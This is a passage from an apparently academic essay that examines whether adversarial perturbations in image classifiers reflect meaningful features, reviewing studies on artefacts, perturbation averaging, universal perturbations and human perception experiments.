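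Pizzochero and Ratti infer that the networks learned some patterns specific to the first hospital's staining and others that cancer produces at both hospitals. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, which counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every pixel. The staining patterns pass this test as well as the cancer patterns do, so a pattern can be real without being projectible to another hospital.

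Their experiment didn't isolate the two kinds of pattern. They also varied the colours at random during training, which probably discouraged the networks from relying on the stain and may partly explain the small drop at the second hospital.

Pizzochero and Ratti also compare networks with general relativity. Physicists chose that theory partly because of principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, that did not come from the data it was fitted to. Those principles gave them a reason to extend it to starlight bending around the sun. The constraints on a typical network are generic, so nearly everything we can infer from it about a new picture rests on patterns in its training data. To rely on a brittle pattern in new conditions, we therefore need a separate account of where it comes from.

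### Artefacts

Buckner asks for such an account, and argues that researchers have treated non-robust features either as noise or as real patterns in the data, overlooking the possibility that they are artefacts. Buckner defines artefacts as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world.

Lens flare is an artefact made up of the streaks and discs that a bright light causes in a photograph. It carries information about where the light is and how strong it is, so it isn't noise. But nobody standing in the scene would see the discs, and their shape depends on the lens as well as the light. A viewer who knows about flare can use it to locate the sun, but someone unfamiliar with it might mistake it for an object.

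Buckner's most mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from 0 to 1, the sum overshoots to about 1.09 just after the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but not lower, so it is an accurate guide to the jump's position but not its height. In a recording of a heartbeat, Buckner suggests, the overshoot might help a doctor time the phases of each beat, but using its height to set the voltage of a pacemaker could be a serious mistake.

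This is why artefacts can't be classified simply as signal or error. The same overshoot is informative for one question and misleading for another, and testing predictive accuracy on the first question won't reveal the problem with the second. Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on what its maker wanted. Buckner notes, for example, that the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose.

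A feature isn't an artefact just because people can't understand it, either. Many birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell where most people have three, so these birds can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us.

### How to tell an artefact from a pattern

Buckner proposes several ways to find out which non-robust features are artefacts. One is to sort them into types and work out what produces each type. Engineers did this for the checkerboard patterns that spoiled early pictures generated by neural networks. They traced the patterns to the step size of one operation in the network and reduced them by changing that operation.

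Buckner starts such a classification with Goh's two examples. Sums of many weak patterns might deserve a place in science, while mixtures of a useful feature with irrelevant noise are as contrived as grue, and we could replace them with the useful feature alone. Buckner mistakenly describes Goh's sums as robust. Goh built them as examples of useful features that are not robust, so a feature Buckner would keep can be brittle.

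Another approach is triangulation, which Buckner borrows from sociology. Researchers study the same question with several methods and trust an answer more if the methods agree. If many kinds of network find the same feature, it is less likely to be a by-product of one of them.

Li and colleagues came close to such a test when they found that adversarial examples transfer better between network designs than between training methods. This suggests that the features are not by-products of a single design, though they could still be by-products of training with labels. Buckner foresaw that researchers wouldn't know what to vary until they knew which choices produce which features.

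In a 2019 commentary, Eric Wallace argued that the second network in the relabelling experiment simply inherits what the first one learned, because the first network supplies the labels. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that features pass from one network to the other, and replied that this was their hypothesis. If the features had no connection with real photographs, inheriting them would not help the second network classify real photographs. The reply rules out pure noise but not artefacts, since lens flare would also help a network find the sun in new photographs.

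Buckner's longer paper adds a causal test. If scientists could use a feature to change the thing they study, such as making a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the feature was more than an artefact. Buckner gives an example of a signal that predicts something without giving any control over it. While living in Germany, Buckner often cycled through a forest where the flickering sunlight set off migraine auras, jagged shapes that spread across the field of vision. The auras happened nowhere else during the stay, so they perfectly predicted the forest, but stopping them with medicine would not have changed the trees.

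This test suits science better than photography, because editing a photograph doesn't change the animal in it, whether the edit removes a cat's fur stripes or its ears. A fair test would change the animal and check whether the picture changed too. Trimming the cat's fur would probably remove the stripes from the picture, which would be evidence that they are semantic.

### Does a meaningful feature have to survive different processing?

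Some researchers set a stricter standard than Buckner. Li and colleagues, for example, expected real features to help under several kinds of training. One could also expect a feature to keep working when images are blurred or otherwise altered. The brittle patterns in Mouton and colleagues' medical images were mostly of little use after such changes.

But a meaningful feature can fail such a test. Blurring a page makes the letters unreadable, and a black-and-white photograph doesn't show whether a traffic light is red. In these cases the processing destroys the feature, so the failure isn't evidence that the feature was meaningless beforehand. A failure is stronger evidence that a feature is meaningless if the feature is still there but no longer goes with the label. Stain darkness would fail this way if the first hospital happened to stain its cancerous slides more darkly and the second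 did not.

Blur probably erases many fine patterns, so the poor results on blurred pictures don't show which kind of failure occurred. Finding out would require measuring whether the pattern was still present in the altered pictures. Either kind is a good reason not to rely on the feature in a hospital that might receive blurred scans.

### Is the preference for robust features only human?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon", because brittle features look like mistakes only under a notion of similarity that people chose. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that if the test pictures did not require the behaviour we wanted, we are at fault, not the program.

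This is right about ordinary training, but the preference is less arbitrary than it suggests. People want a classifier to work with different cameras, in different light and after a file has been compressed. A machine without human-like eyesight would need the same stability if it had to act on pictures from many sources. People also choose the categories. Pixels alone don't determine whether huskies and wolves belong in different classes, so the accuracy that makes a brittle feature "useful" already depends on human choices.

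The norm ball doesn't represent human similarity well either. A network can be robust in the technical sense and still rely on features that people don't use, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with their "overly robust" features. This is also a problem for Buckner's classification, which equates robust features with the ones people can understand and non-robust features with the ones they can't. People understand the decimal point even though it is a non-robust feature, and they may not understand an overly robust one.

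Freiesleben's objection to networks doesn't depend on whether brittle features are meaningful. He argues that even if part of a panda's texture resembles a gibbon's, the animal's shape should outweigh it. On this view, the network mistakenly gives too much weight to a genuine clue. But how much weight is too much depends on the pictures the network will be given. In the earlier example with two numbers, giving the brittle number far more weight than the robust one was a mistake only when an attacker could change the data.

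Philosophers also disagree about whether people could learn to understand these features. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of research on explaining AI systems, calls this questionable. Buckner leaves open whether special training or augmented-reality headsets might help. A magnifying glass would be enough for something like the fur stripes, but a pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels might stay unreadable at any magnification.

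Florian Boge, another philosopher, has a stricter standard for meaning. In Freiesleben's summary of Boge's 2023 paper, networks learn stand-ins that function like concepts in certain settings but don't capture their meaning or their relations to other concepts. A person who recognises fur also knows that it keeps an animal warm and that it sheds. An image classifier that responds to fur may have learned only that it goes with the label "cat". By Boge's standard, this limitation would apply as much to a robust network's response to ears as to a standard network's response to faint stripes.

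## Do adversarial perturbations contain patterns that people recognise?

The difference between an original photograph and its attacked copy usually looks like coloured static when amplified. Many researchers take this as a sign that the features involved mean nothing to people, but static can also hide recognisable patterns. Researchers have found several ways to remove it, and some of the patterns underneath look like sharks, bird heads or buildings. It is less clear that these shapes are the brittle features that mislead networks.

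### Small parts of familiar things

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many brittle features respond to small parts of things that people do recognise. They distinguish three types of pattern:

- **Type A** patterns are large and recognisable, such as the shape of a whole dog. Robust features respond to these.
- **Type B** patterns are small details that accompany type A patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They predict the label, but a small change can erase them, and they may look meaningless on their own.
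- **Type C** patterns are artefacts of the dataset. They also predict the label, but have nothing to do with type A patterns.

Springer and colleagues call type B patterns "entangled" with type A. They combined two constructions from Ilyas and colleagues to test whether networks learn type B patterns. They trained networks on relabelled pictures, which should teach mainly brittle features, and tested them on pictures rebuilt from a robust network's responses, in which only robust features should predict the label. A network that had learned only type C patterns would do no better than chance on these pictures.

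| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, random relabelling | CIFAR-10, systematic | ImageNet-9, random | ImageNet-9, systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

*The budget is the 2-norm limit used to train the robust network. ImageNet-9 has nine groups of animals, in pictures 64 pixels wide.*

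Systematic relabelling is again the stricter test. On ImageNet-9, the network still did about twice as well as guessing. On CIFAR-10, it beat guessing by only one to three points, which only weakly supports the hypothesis.

The rebuilt pictures may also not be as free of brittle features as the argument requires. Crawford and colleagues found signs that such pictures still contain some. A network trained with a budget of 1/16 is barely robust, so pictures rebuilt from its responses probably keep many patterns that a larger attack could erase. The relabelled network could use those patterns directly, whether or not they belong to anything larger. This explanation works less well for the ImageNet-9 pictures rebuilt at a budget of 1.

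Even if the hypothesis is right, a detail that always appears on dogs may not look like part of a dog when someone sees it alone. Springer and colleagues had no human participants, so their experiments cannot show whether people recognise such details.

### What transfer can reveal about meaning

Many small details can show that a picture contains a dog, and each network may learn different ones. Springer and colleagues therefore expected networks to agree more about large patterns than about details, which would make attacks on robust networks transfer better. They perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 2 in 2-norm to attack source networks of varying robustness, then tested the perturbed pictures on standard networks with other designs.

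Attacks that only had to cause some error transferred slightly better from a slightly robust source network than from a standard one, and transferred best at a training budget of about 1/16. The benefit was much larger for attacks that had to produce a chosen wrong label, which mostly failed when the source was standard and succeeded far more often when it was slightly robust.

A perturbation that transfers doesn't depend on a quirk of one network. But networks trained on the same pictures can also share a type C artefact, such as the darker staining of cancerous slides in the earlier hospital example. Transfer therefore doesn't show whether a pattern is type B or type C, or what people would see in it.

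### Averaging over 270 networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, put the question to people. They suspected that ordinary perturbations hide recognisable shapes for two reasons: each perturbation contains a lot of noise, and each network has learned only part of what makes an object recognisable. Averaging over many networks should reduce the noise and assemble the parts. Their procedure for each photograph was:

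1. Make ten copies and add different faint random noise to each.
2. Attack every copy with each of 270 ImageNet networks, which gives 2,700 perturbations.
3. Average the perturbations.
4. For display, reverse the sign of the average and rescale it to the brightness and contrast of a typical photograph.

Menn and colleagues used 200 photographs, ten from each of 20 classes. For the human test, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.02, about 5/255, and could aim for any wrong answer. The averaged perturbations were divided into four equal sets. Twelve people judged each set without seeing the photographs, choosing from the 20 class names. After the best and worst scores in each group were left out, people named the original photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

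VGG-16, a network outside the 270, correctly classified 5.5% of the perturbations from single networks, about the same as guessing, and 56.0% of the averaged ones. People were not tested on the perturbations from single networks.

The averaged perturbations were also strong attacks. Menn and colleagues replaced every value in each perturbation with +0.02 or −0.02, according to its sign, so that all the perturbations had the same norm. They then added the perturbations to the photographs and tested four networks outside the 270. The averaged perturbations reduced the networks' average accuracy from 81.8% to 13.2%. The single-network perturbations came from one of these four, ResNet-50, so its results are best considered separately.

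| Change to the photographs | ResNet-50 | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Random noise | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Perturbation made for ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Perturbation averaged over 270 networks | 13.0% | 13.2% |

Some checks make it unlikely that the shapes are a by-product of the method. The shapes also appeared, though less clearly, without the noisy copies. They appeared with two attacks that search by trial and error instead of following gradients, but these attacks needed so much computation that one was tested on only 40 photographs and the other on 10. Menn and colleagues also let attacked pixel values go outside the normal range, because they noticed that forcing the values back into range makes a perturbation look more like its photograph.

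They next tested the part of each perturbation that fell on the object separately from the part that fell on the background. Across three attacks, the object part alone lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while the background part alone lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the background covered slightly more of the picture.

Menn and colleagues take this as evidence that recognisable features cause most of the attack's effect. But for this test they counted everything inside the object's outline as recognisable. A network that bases its answer on the object would be more sensitive to changes there even if those changes looked like static. A more direct test would be to blur the averaged perturbation until only its coarse shape remained, and then attack with that.

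### A faded shark and a hen with a bigger crest

In the averaged perturbations, people recognised the object already in the photograph. The perturbation for a photograph of a shark, for example, contains a shark with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the photograph makes the shark fainter. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect.

The 0.03 change to the striped picture from earlier works this way. The perturbation is a set of faint stripes with light and dark swapped. If it were reversed and amplified, like the perturbations shown to Menn and colleagues' participants, anyone would recognise the original picture. But the perturbation contains no sign of any other category and only lowers the picture's contrast.

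Masking is therefore different from a brittle feature that makes a network answer "cat" while people still see a dog. The shape of a shark may well be a robust feature, which a small change can weaken but not reverse. Something in the averaged perturbations changed the networks' answers, but the human test can't show whether the cause was the fading outline or finer detail on top of it.

Perturbations that add parts of another class would be better evidence, and Menn and colleagues found some when they attacked images towards a chosen class. They call this the generation effect. In one averaged example, an attack towards "tiger" made a Siamese cat's fur more orange, strengthened its stripes and turned its blue eyes orange. In another, an attack towards "cock" gave a hen a larger, redder crest and brighter feathers.

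The generation effect has much less support than masking. Menn and colleagues illustrate it with examples but report no human test. They chose closely related classes because the effect tends to disappear between distant ones. There are many ways to make a car more like a snake, so different networks make different changes, which cancel out when averaged.

They also suggest that recognisable features partly explain the relabelling result from Ilyas and colleagues. Masking cannot explain much of it, since a faded dog labelled "cat" contains nothing about cats. The generation effect could explain much of it, but the relabelled pictures used perturbations from a single network, and nobody had shown the effect in such perturbations for photographs.

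Single-network perturbations are easier to interpret when the images are simpler. On MNIST, a separate network identified the original digit from 46% of the single-network perturbations made with one attack, and averaging did not raise that figure. For two other attacks, the figures were only 17% and 18%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was close to chance for all three attacks until Menn and colleagues averaged the perturbations.

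### What averaging selects

Menn and colleagues argue, correctly, that averaging adds nothing new to the perturbations, but it can greatly change the proportions of what is already there. Suppose each network's perturbation is the sum of a part that all the networks share, with a 2-norm of 1, and a part of its own, with a 2-norm of 10. The shared part makes up about 1% of the perturbation's squared norm. If the networks' own parts are unrelated, averaging over 270 networks shrinks them by a factor of √270, or about 16, to a norm of 0.6. The shared part then makes up 73% of the average's squared norm.

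So the average can look like a shark even if shark-like patterns make up very little of each original perturbation. The results for ResNet-50 are consistent with this. Its own perturbation reduced its accuracy to zero but lowered the other networks' accuracy by only 18 points. Much of the damage therefore came from patterns or quirks that the other networks did not share. The averaged perturbation harmed the other three networks much more and ResNet-50 slightly less.

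*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar conflict between networks in attacks on up to 64 classifiers at once. With a common attack method, the networks' gradients increasingly cancelled each other out as more networks were added, until the attack stalled. Liu and colleagues suspect this happens because the gradients of ordinary networks "commonly lack semantics" and point in random directions. With a method that looks for changes on which the networks agree, adding networks made the attacks transfer better and the perturbations look more like the target class.

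Using several resolutions is another way to filter a perturbation, besides requiring agreement between networks. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) optimised images for classifiers at several resolutions at once and obtained coherent pictures where the usual procedure gives adversarial patterns, though it does not fully explain why. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) attacked networks that themselves process several resolutions. In one example, the attack turned parts of a bicycle frame into a snake's body. But the attack could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit, so these recognisable changes are not evidence about features that a change of 8/255 can destroy.

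### One perturbation for many pictures

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's prediction on many pictures. To make one for a target class t, an attacker tries to find the δ within the budget that minimises the average of L(f(x + δ), t) over a set of pictures x. Since the same δ has to work on all of them, it can't simply be the negative of what each picture shows, so any recognisable object in it is more likely to belong to the target class.

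*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) reported that universal perturbations can resemble the target. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) studied them in more detail, using ImageNet photographs sorted into ten groups and a 2-norm limit of 6. When amplified, the universal perturbations contained shapes like dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and car outlines, while ordinary perturbations for the same network did not.

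Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from each universal perturbation and measured how well each patch worked alone. The most effective patches looked most like the target class. When the researchers shifted whole perturbations across the pictures by more than eight pixels, ordinary perturbations did no better than chance, while universal ones still worked fairly often. This is a further, if modest, similarity to human vision, since people can recognise a bird wherever it is in a picture.

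In the relabelling experiment, networks learned much less from the more recognisable patterns than from the less recognisable ones, which suggests that the more recognisable ones are not better clues to the label.

| Pictures and limit | Ordinary perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, 2-norm 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet groups, ∞-norm 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

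*Accuracy on ordinary test pictures after random relabelling. Guessing would give 10%.*

One possible reason is that many training pictures shared the same universal perturbation, which gave the new network few examples to learn from. But using more distinct perturbations raised accuracy only marginally. Robust features also explain only part of the result, since the ∞-norm version still scored 19.1% with systematic relabelling.

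Park and colleagues then varied how many pictures each perturbation had to work on. Accuracy after relabelling was 74.5% for one picture, 57.1% for two, 34.3% for 16 and 21.8% for 32. Recognisable shapes became obvious only from about 64 pictures. Most of the predictive information had gone before the shapes became obvious, so the change wasn't simply a trade of predictive information for shapes. Dividing the perturbation budget between pictures doesn't explain the fall in accuracy either, since ordinary perturbations at half the norm still gave 76.6%.

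Park and colleagues also found that universal perturbations transferred less well than ordinary ones, both to a second network of the same design and to one of a different design. This result is a problem for Menn and colleagues' suggestion that recognisable features help explain why perturbations transfer, because the ordinary perturbations looked like static. The two studies are compatible if networks share many patterns and people can recognise only some of them.

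The bird shapes seem to be brittle as well as recognisable. Park and colleagues amplified a universal perturbation made for a standard network, but a robust network did not respond to it at any strength they tried. The robust network did respond to a perturbation made for a robust network. The researchers conclude that some brittle features may be meaningful but too weak to notice at normal contrast, like a "faint bird head".

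This is the most direct evidence that a brittle pattern can look like the class it stands for. Each perturbation came from a single network, so no averaging over networks was needed. But Park and colleagues judged the shapes themselves, already knowing the targets. Asking other people to name the target class, as Menn and colleagues did for the original class, would show how recognisable the shapes are without that knowledge.

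### When people and networks see different things

A shape that people recognise in a perturbation might represent something else in the network. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found a possible case while attacking CLIP networks, which match pictures with captions. Their universal perturbations, with an ∞-norm limit of 12/255, had no target class and only had to move CLIP's response to a picture away from its original response. Many looked like buildings mixed with nonsense writing, and the shapes became clearer as the attack used more networks.

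CLIP did not seem to recognise buildings in these patterns. It most often labelled attacked food photographs "cheese plate", "grilled cheese sandwich" or "cheesecake". It classified 76.0% of attacked road signs as ice warnings, and its most common label for photographs of scenes was "cheese factory", at 30.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that people and networks interpret the patterns differently.

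The cheese result is weaker evidence than it seems. The list of foods contained no buildings, so CLIP had to choose a food, and a cheese factory is a kind of building. ImageNet is a fairer test because its classes include several kinds of building, and there the most common answer was "jay", a bird, at only 18.0%. On the other hand, the output of captioning models overlaps with what people see in the pattern. These models described some attacked landscapes as book or album covers, and a few captions mentioned a building or a city that was not in the original photograph.

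Huang and colleagues also found that attacks on CLIP networks further trained on satellite and aerial images produced perturbations that looked like such images, even when the attacks used ordinary ImageNet photographs. The shapes in the perturbations therefore reflect something the networks learned, although the networks may not use them to represent what a viewer sees in them.

Attacks that people use in practice may contain similar shapes. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report that attacks on CLIP networks tend to leave visible features in high-resolution pictures, even at perturbation sizes of 4/255 or 8/255. They suggest that this partly explains why the attacks transfer so well.

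Establishing what information a network extracts from a perturbation requires examining the network's internal responses, not just looking at the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested whether this is feasible by using sparse autoencoders to break down a large vision network's responses to attacked and ordinary pictures into separate features. It draws no firm conclusions about what the features mean.

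## Do adversarial perturbations sway human judgement?

In the tests where people recognised sharks and other animals in averaged perturbations, they saw each perturbation alone and amplified. An attacker adds a perturbation to a photograph of something else, at a small fraction of that strength. People may be unable to identify it there, but it could still sway some of them towards the wrong answer. This effect would be easy to miss with a clear photograph of a cat, because people will say "cat" nearly every time. Researchers have therefore designed tasks in which the answer is less obvious from the photograph.

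### A sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions). Ten frames of high-contrast random noise followed every photograph. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to report a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session.

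People make mistakes at that speed even on unaltered pictures, so a small rise in errors can be measured. Elsayed and colleagues also wanted to limit the brain's use of feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones, because the networks they attacked have no such feedback.

Each perturbation came from attacking ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added front layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. Every perturbation had an ∞-norm of 32 levels out of 255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. People could see the change, but with time to look they would generally still have named the original animal or vegetable.

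| Version | What people saw | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | A cat | How often people err at this speed |
| Attacked | A cat perturbed towards "dog" | Whether the attack adds errors |
| Flipped | A cat with the same perturbation upside down | Whether any such noise adds as many errors |
| No right answer | An aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with only "cat" and "dog" as answers | Whether the attack decides which wrong answer people give |

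Attacked pictures caused more errors than flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports these data as its first experiment, with an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower on attacked pictures in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person's results on one pair of categories.

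Flipping a perturbation doesn't change any of its p-norms, but it changed people's error rate. The flip had a much larger effect on networks. The unflipped attacks fooled two networks outside the original ten between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

The flipped perturbation rules out the explanation that noise of this size and texture makes any picture harder to recognize, but it doesn't rule out obstruction, since the unflipped perturbation might cover the parts of a cat that distinguish it from a dog.

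The pictures with no right answer avoid that problem, because covering up parts of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". Elsayed and colleagues raised the norm to 40 levels for these pictures, and people chose the attacker's category more than half the time in all three groups. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. It was clear only when people answered quickly.

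Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their attacks fool people who are short of time, but not people who can look for as long as they like. They had little evidence for the second claim. They invited readers to look at the published examples, and they emailed 13 participants about one picture of a spider. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time with the cats and dogs. These people were wrong on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the flipped ones, so some of the effect remains without time pressure. The researchers accept that obstruction might explain part of it.

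Bartoldson and colleagues contrast the 2018 conclusion with their finding that common attacks do fool people. They used small CIFAR-10 images that a very robust network had already misclassified, so the two results do not directly conflict.

### Guessing what the machine said

A year later, the psychologists Zhou and Firestone tested a wider range of adversarial images without a time limit in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They told participants that a machine had given "surprising answers" to some pictures and asked them to work out what it had said. In one of the eight experiments, they instead asked participants what the picture showed.

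Most of the experiments used "fooling images" from a 2015 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. These are abstract patterns that a program evolved until a network classified them as objects with high confidence. They have no original photograph, so they have no norm limit. The later experiments used altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading surface texture.

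| Pictures and task | People above chance | Average agreement with the network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
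| Images like television static, eight options | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two options | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture, two options | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone reported the "above chance" column throughout and concluded that human and machine classification are "robustly related". They gave the average agreement only for the first experiment. The other averages come from a reanalysis of their public data by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

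### How 100% can mean 52%

Suppose 100 people each see 48 pictures, choose between two labels for each, and pick the network's label 25 times. Guessing would give 24 on average, so all 100 people are above chance, but they agree with the network on only 52% of their answers.

A weak tendency that nearly everyone has can put a very high share of people above chance, and the altered digits are a real example. Zhou and Firestone reported that 89% of participants matched the network more often than the 11.1% expected from guessing. About the same share would do so if every participant had a 16% probability of matching the network on each of the 100 digits.

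Someone who guesses randomly among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of participants guessing at random would be counted as agreeing. Among the 335 real participants in the two experiments with 48 labels, nobody matched the network on half or more of the pictures.

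Luck also puts some people and pictures just above chance level. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post, reanalyzed the first experiment, counting only the people and pictures whose agreement was statistically distinguishable from guessing. The share of people fell from 98% to 81.2%, and the share of pictures from 94% to 85.4%.

Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues and defended the original count in comments that the journal published with it. He argued that if 95% of people on a diet lose weight, the diet can't be called totally ineffective, however little each person loses. An average can also mislead, because a few large losses can produce an average loss even when most people gain weight. Zhou and Firestone were testing Nguyen and colleagues' statement that the fooling images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and both the count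 and the average refute it.

I think Firestone is right about that statement. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2019 paper had claimed more, including "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine, and their averages do not support a claim that strong.

### Changing the answer options

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five new experiments, each with about 200 people. The first used ten of the fooling images, including a glowing orange curve that a network had classified as a volcano with high confidence. People chose one of four labels for each image, so guessing would have given 25%. They chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three were random, but 28.5% of the time when the other three also suited the picture, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve.

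Firestone objected that people had picked the competing labels because they seemed to fit, so other people were bound to like them too. That is true, but the competing labels were also among the 1,000 ImageNet labels available to the network, and it was still more than 99% confident in "volcano". The even split also suggests that people found "volcano" about as good a fit as labels chosen for their resemblance to the picture. An orange curve narrows the possibilities for a person but leaves more than one open, whereas it was enough for the network to pick a single label.

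The remaining experiments changed the pictures:

- For ten categories, a separate group first picked the fooling images that looked most and least like the category. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both.
- With ten possible answers, people agreed with the network on 26% of fooling images made for ImageNet networks. For images made for digit classifiers, agreement was close to the 10% expected from guessing.
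- For new static-like images made by following a network's gradients, agreement was at chance, and no single image did reliably better.
- Twenty fooling images had received the same label from at least nine out of ten networks. People agreed with that label well above chance when the alternatives were random, and slightly below chance when the alternatives were good competitors.

The third result seems to contradict the 29% that Zhou and Firestone found for static. Their eight images came from a different program, and they noted that each contained a small object-like patch if one looked very closely. All eight stayed on the screen throughout, and people did better in later trials. Zhou and Firestone interpreted the improvement as learning. Process of elimination may also have helped, since anyone who had confidently matched two or three images would have had fewer left to choose from.

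The last result bears on Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target category if an attack is visible, works across networks and survives changes such as rotation. Whether the twenty shared images support this depends on the comparison, because they looked more like the network's label than like a random one, but no more like it than like a good competing label.

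This dispute is mainly about recognition. If people can guess why a machine called something a bagel, that does not mean their own judgement has changed. Zhou and Firestone made a similar distinction when they wrote that a cloud can look *like* a dog without looking as if it *is* one. They also doubted that anybody could find a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice, and suspected that this was due to the limits of human eyesight rather than any difference in how people recognise objects.

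### Two almost identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues came close to testing the panda case. Their next three experiments used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, compared with about one level for the panda. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same thing, so any consistent preference must have come from the perturbations.

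The researchers made the perturbations by attacking six ImageNet networks together. They also required the attack to work after random rotations, shifts and changes in size, because online participants would view the images on different screens and from different distances. Each person made 96 experimental choices and eight easy ones that checked attention, such as choosing the more cat-like of an ordinary cat and an ordinary dog.

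| Experiment | People | The two pictures, for the question "more cat-like?" | Average shift towards the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat perturbed to look more like a cat to networks, and the same cat perturbed to look less like one | 3–5 points |
| 3 | 396 | A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5–7 points |
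| 4 | 389 | A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph perturbed towards "truck" | 5–7 points |

*The shift is the number of percentage points above 50%, averaged over all four perturbation sizes. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.*

The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, and it appeared for all four categories or category pairs in each experiment. Even a perturbation of 2 levels produced a statistically reliable bias in all three experiments.

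The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural, since people can say which of two cat pictures looks more like a cat. But a difference in sharpness could also explain the result. If the first perturbation happened to sharpen the picture and the second blurred it, people would pick the sharper cat without responding to anything specific to cats.

Experiment 3 compares a perturbation with its mirror image, so the two are equal in norm and in every other statistic that ignores position and direction. If the perturbation worked by adding a free-standing shape, such as a faint cat's head, both versions should look about equally cat-like, because a mirrored cat's head is still a cat's head. People chose the unmirrored version more often, so much of the effect probably comes from how the perturbation lines up with edges and surfaces already in the photograph. Alignment can also affect visibility,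 and people did find the unmirrored pictures more distorted, but Veerabadran and colleagues report from a further control that perceived distortion did not drive the choices.

Experiment 4 is the most convincing because the researchers asked two questions about the same pair of pictures. Suppose someone sees nothing cat-like or truck-like in either picture and always picks the sharper one, which happens to be the one perturbed towards "cat". That choice counts as agreeing with the networks when the question is "more cat-like?" and as disagreeing when it is "more truck-like?", so the person scores 50%. The same goes for a preference for brighter, noisier or more attractive pictures. People can score above 50% only if they change their choice when the question changes.

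The drawback is that the questions are strange. People had to decide, for instance, which of two photographs of an omelette looked more like a cat, and they may have interpreted the question differently. They also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, so some may have thought about what a machine would say.

Veerabadran and colleagues checked several other explanations for the bias. A few unusual pictures did not account for it, and people were no more sensitive to perturbations that stood out, such as texture across a plain sky. When people classified single pictures perturbed by 16 levels, they made relatively few mistakes.

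### 52% against 85%

In Experiment 4, at 2 levels, people gave the predicted answer on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations gave the predicted answer 85.3% of the time on the same kinds of pair.

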